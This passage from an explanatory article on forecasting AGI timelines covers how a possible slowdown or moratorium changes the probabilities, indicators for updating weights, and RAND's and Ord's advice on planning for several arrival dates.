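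Short forecasts change quickly, which is a reason to keep them fairly broad. The April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues came only three months after their previous forecast, and it brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward by more than a year. If three months of evidence and reflection can move a median that far, the next few years could move it much further, in either direction.

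### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Most forecasts with short timelines describe what would happen if developers went as fast as they could. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 explicitly assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption became less safe in 2026, when AI laboratories paused some of their training.

To drop the assumption that nobody deliberately slows progress, a forecaster needs a probability of a slowdown and a guess about its length. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments or companies halt progress for five of the next ten years. With even weights on the two cases, the chance of machine intelligence within the decade falls from 55% to 50%, and the chance by 2100 stays at about 86%. Far fewer forecasts include a ban that lasts for the rest of the century, but such a ban would affect the chance by 2100 much more. A 10% chance of one lowers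 it from 86% to 78%.

Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence, which would stay in place until someone made a compelling case for lifting it. He distinguishes this from a pause, which implies that development will resume automatically. He told Wiblin that he doesn't yet know where to draw the line, which might be a ceiling on capabilities, a limit on their annual growth, or a limit on the computing power that companies use for automated AI research.

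A forecast can correctly judge a technology feasible and still be wrong about whether people will build it. Forecasters tend to assume that someone will build whatever is feasible and profitable, but Ord gives human genetic enhancement as a counterexample. A century ago, intellectuals widely expected it to follow once scientists understood heredity well enough. Scientists have since gained much of the necessary ability, but most of them don't want to use it. This case may be a poor guide to AI, because companies and armies have much stronger reasons to want more capable AI than anyone had to want cloned humans.

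Progress could also slow without anyone intending it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review from the research organisation RAND, largely assumes that investment and improvement will continue, but names tighter credit, a shortage of computing power and a public backlash as possible causes of another AI winter, a period of little funding or progress. Forecasts can also influence investment. Gordon Moore said his law about transistors had become more or less self-fulfilling, because every chip company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. If investors believe AGI is five years away, they may pay for the data centres that bring it closer.

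### Planning for several dates

A usable forecast includes the milestone, the conditions it assumes and several percentiles. For example, a forecaster might give high-level machine intelligence a 25% chance by 2029, 50% by 2035 and 75% by 2056, assuming no war and no deliberate slowdown. Readers can see what would count as early or late, and can adjust the figures if they think a slowdown is likely.

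She should also say in advance what would change her weights. The RAND review suggests watching for developments such as an AI system that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself. Suppose she gives this an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2028 if current methods suffice (case A) and 40% if they don't. Starting from even weights, she would raise case A to 67% if it happened and lower it to 25% if it didn't. Writing the numbers down beforehand makes it harder to decide afterwards that she had expected the result all along.

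RAND warns against treating such events as trip wires that automatically set off a policy. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to remain difficult for years, and governments didn't change course dramatically after any of these events. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people argue about its significance once a system crosses it. The review still recommends that decision-makers agree on clear triggers, but use them as occasions to reconsider their plans.

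It also recommends using forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around one date. It connects views about missing ideas with dates and priorities as follows:

| View | AGI arrives | Suggested priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice, with small improvements | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Urgent investment in safety; preparation for rapid change |
| Some specific innovations are missing | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Steady growth in capacity; watching key indicators |
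| AI needs a fundamentally new approach | 2050s or later | Rules for narrow AI; funding for varied approaches |

(Language models drafted most of the review's text, and its human authors checked it.)

Someone who can't tell which row is right should start with measures that help in all of them. The review's examples include government staff who understand the technology, independent testing of AI systems and ways to track their abilities. Strict safety requirements in the near term make more sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes more sense if it is distant. Preparing too early also has drawbacks. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the inventions a rule prevented. But if AGI arrives by 2029, many of the preparations the review recommends won't be ready in time.

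Ord describes two ways officials misuse uncertainty. They may choose whichever plausible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or they may wait for the uncertainty to go away, which probably won't happen until it is too late for anything but crude measures. Forethought reports that he wants governments to put more weight on an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least prepared for it.

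He gives nearly the opposite advice to people who already work on AI's risks, because he thinks they may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. In the two-case forecast with even weights, the chance of machine intelligence within five years is 38%, so a five-year project would keep 62% of its expected value. Even so, a project that would do three times as much good as the quick alternative if finished in time is still worth starting. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen likewise argues, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, that people trying to prevent human extinction put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years.

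Ord told Wiblin that individuals can specialise in preparing for particular AGI dates, as long as somebody is working on each plausible period. Someone who can influence this year's decisions should do so, while someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up just because AGI might come first.

A government can also start the slow parts of a policy early and leave the expensive parts until they are needed. In RAND's example, higher unemployment payments can wait until people are losing their jobs, but the laws, budgets and offices needed to pay them take years to set up.
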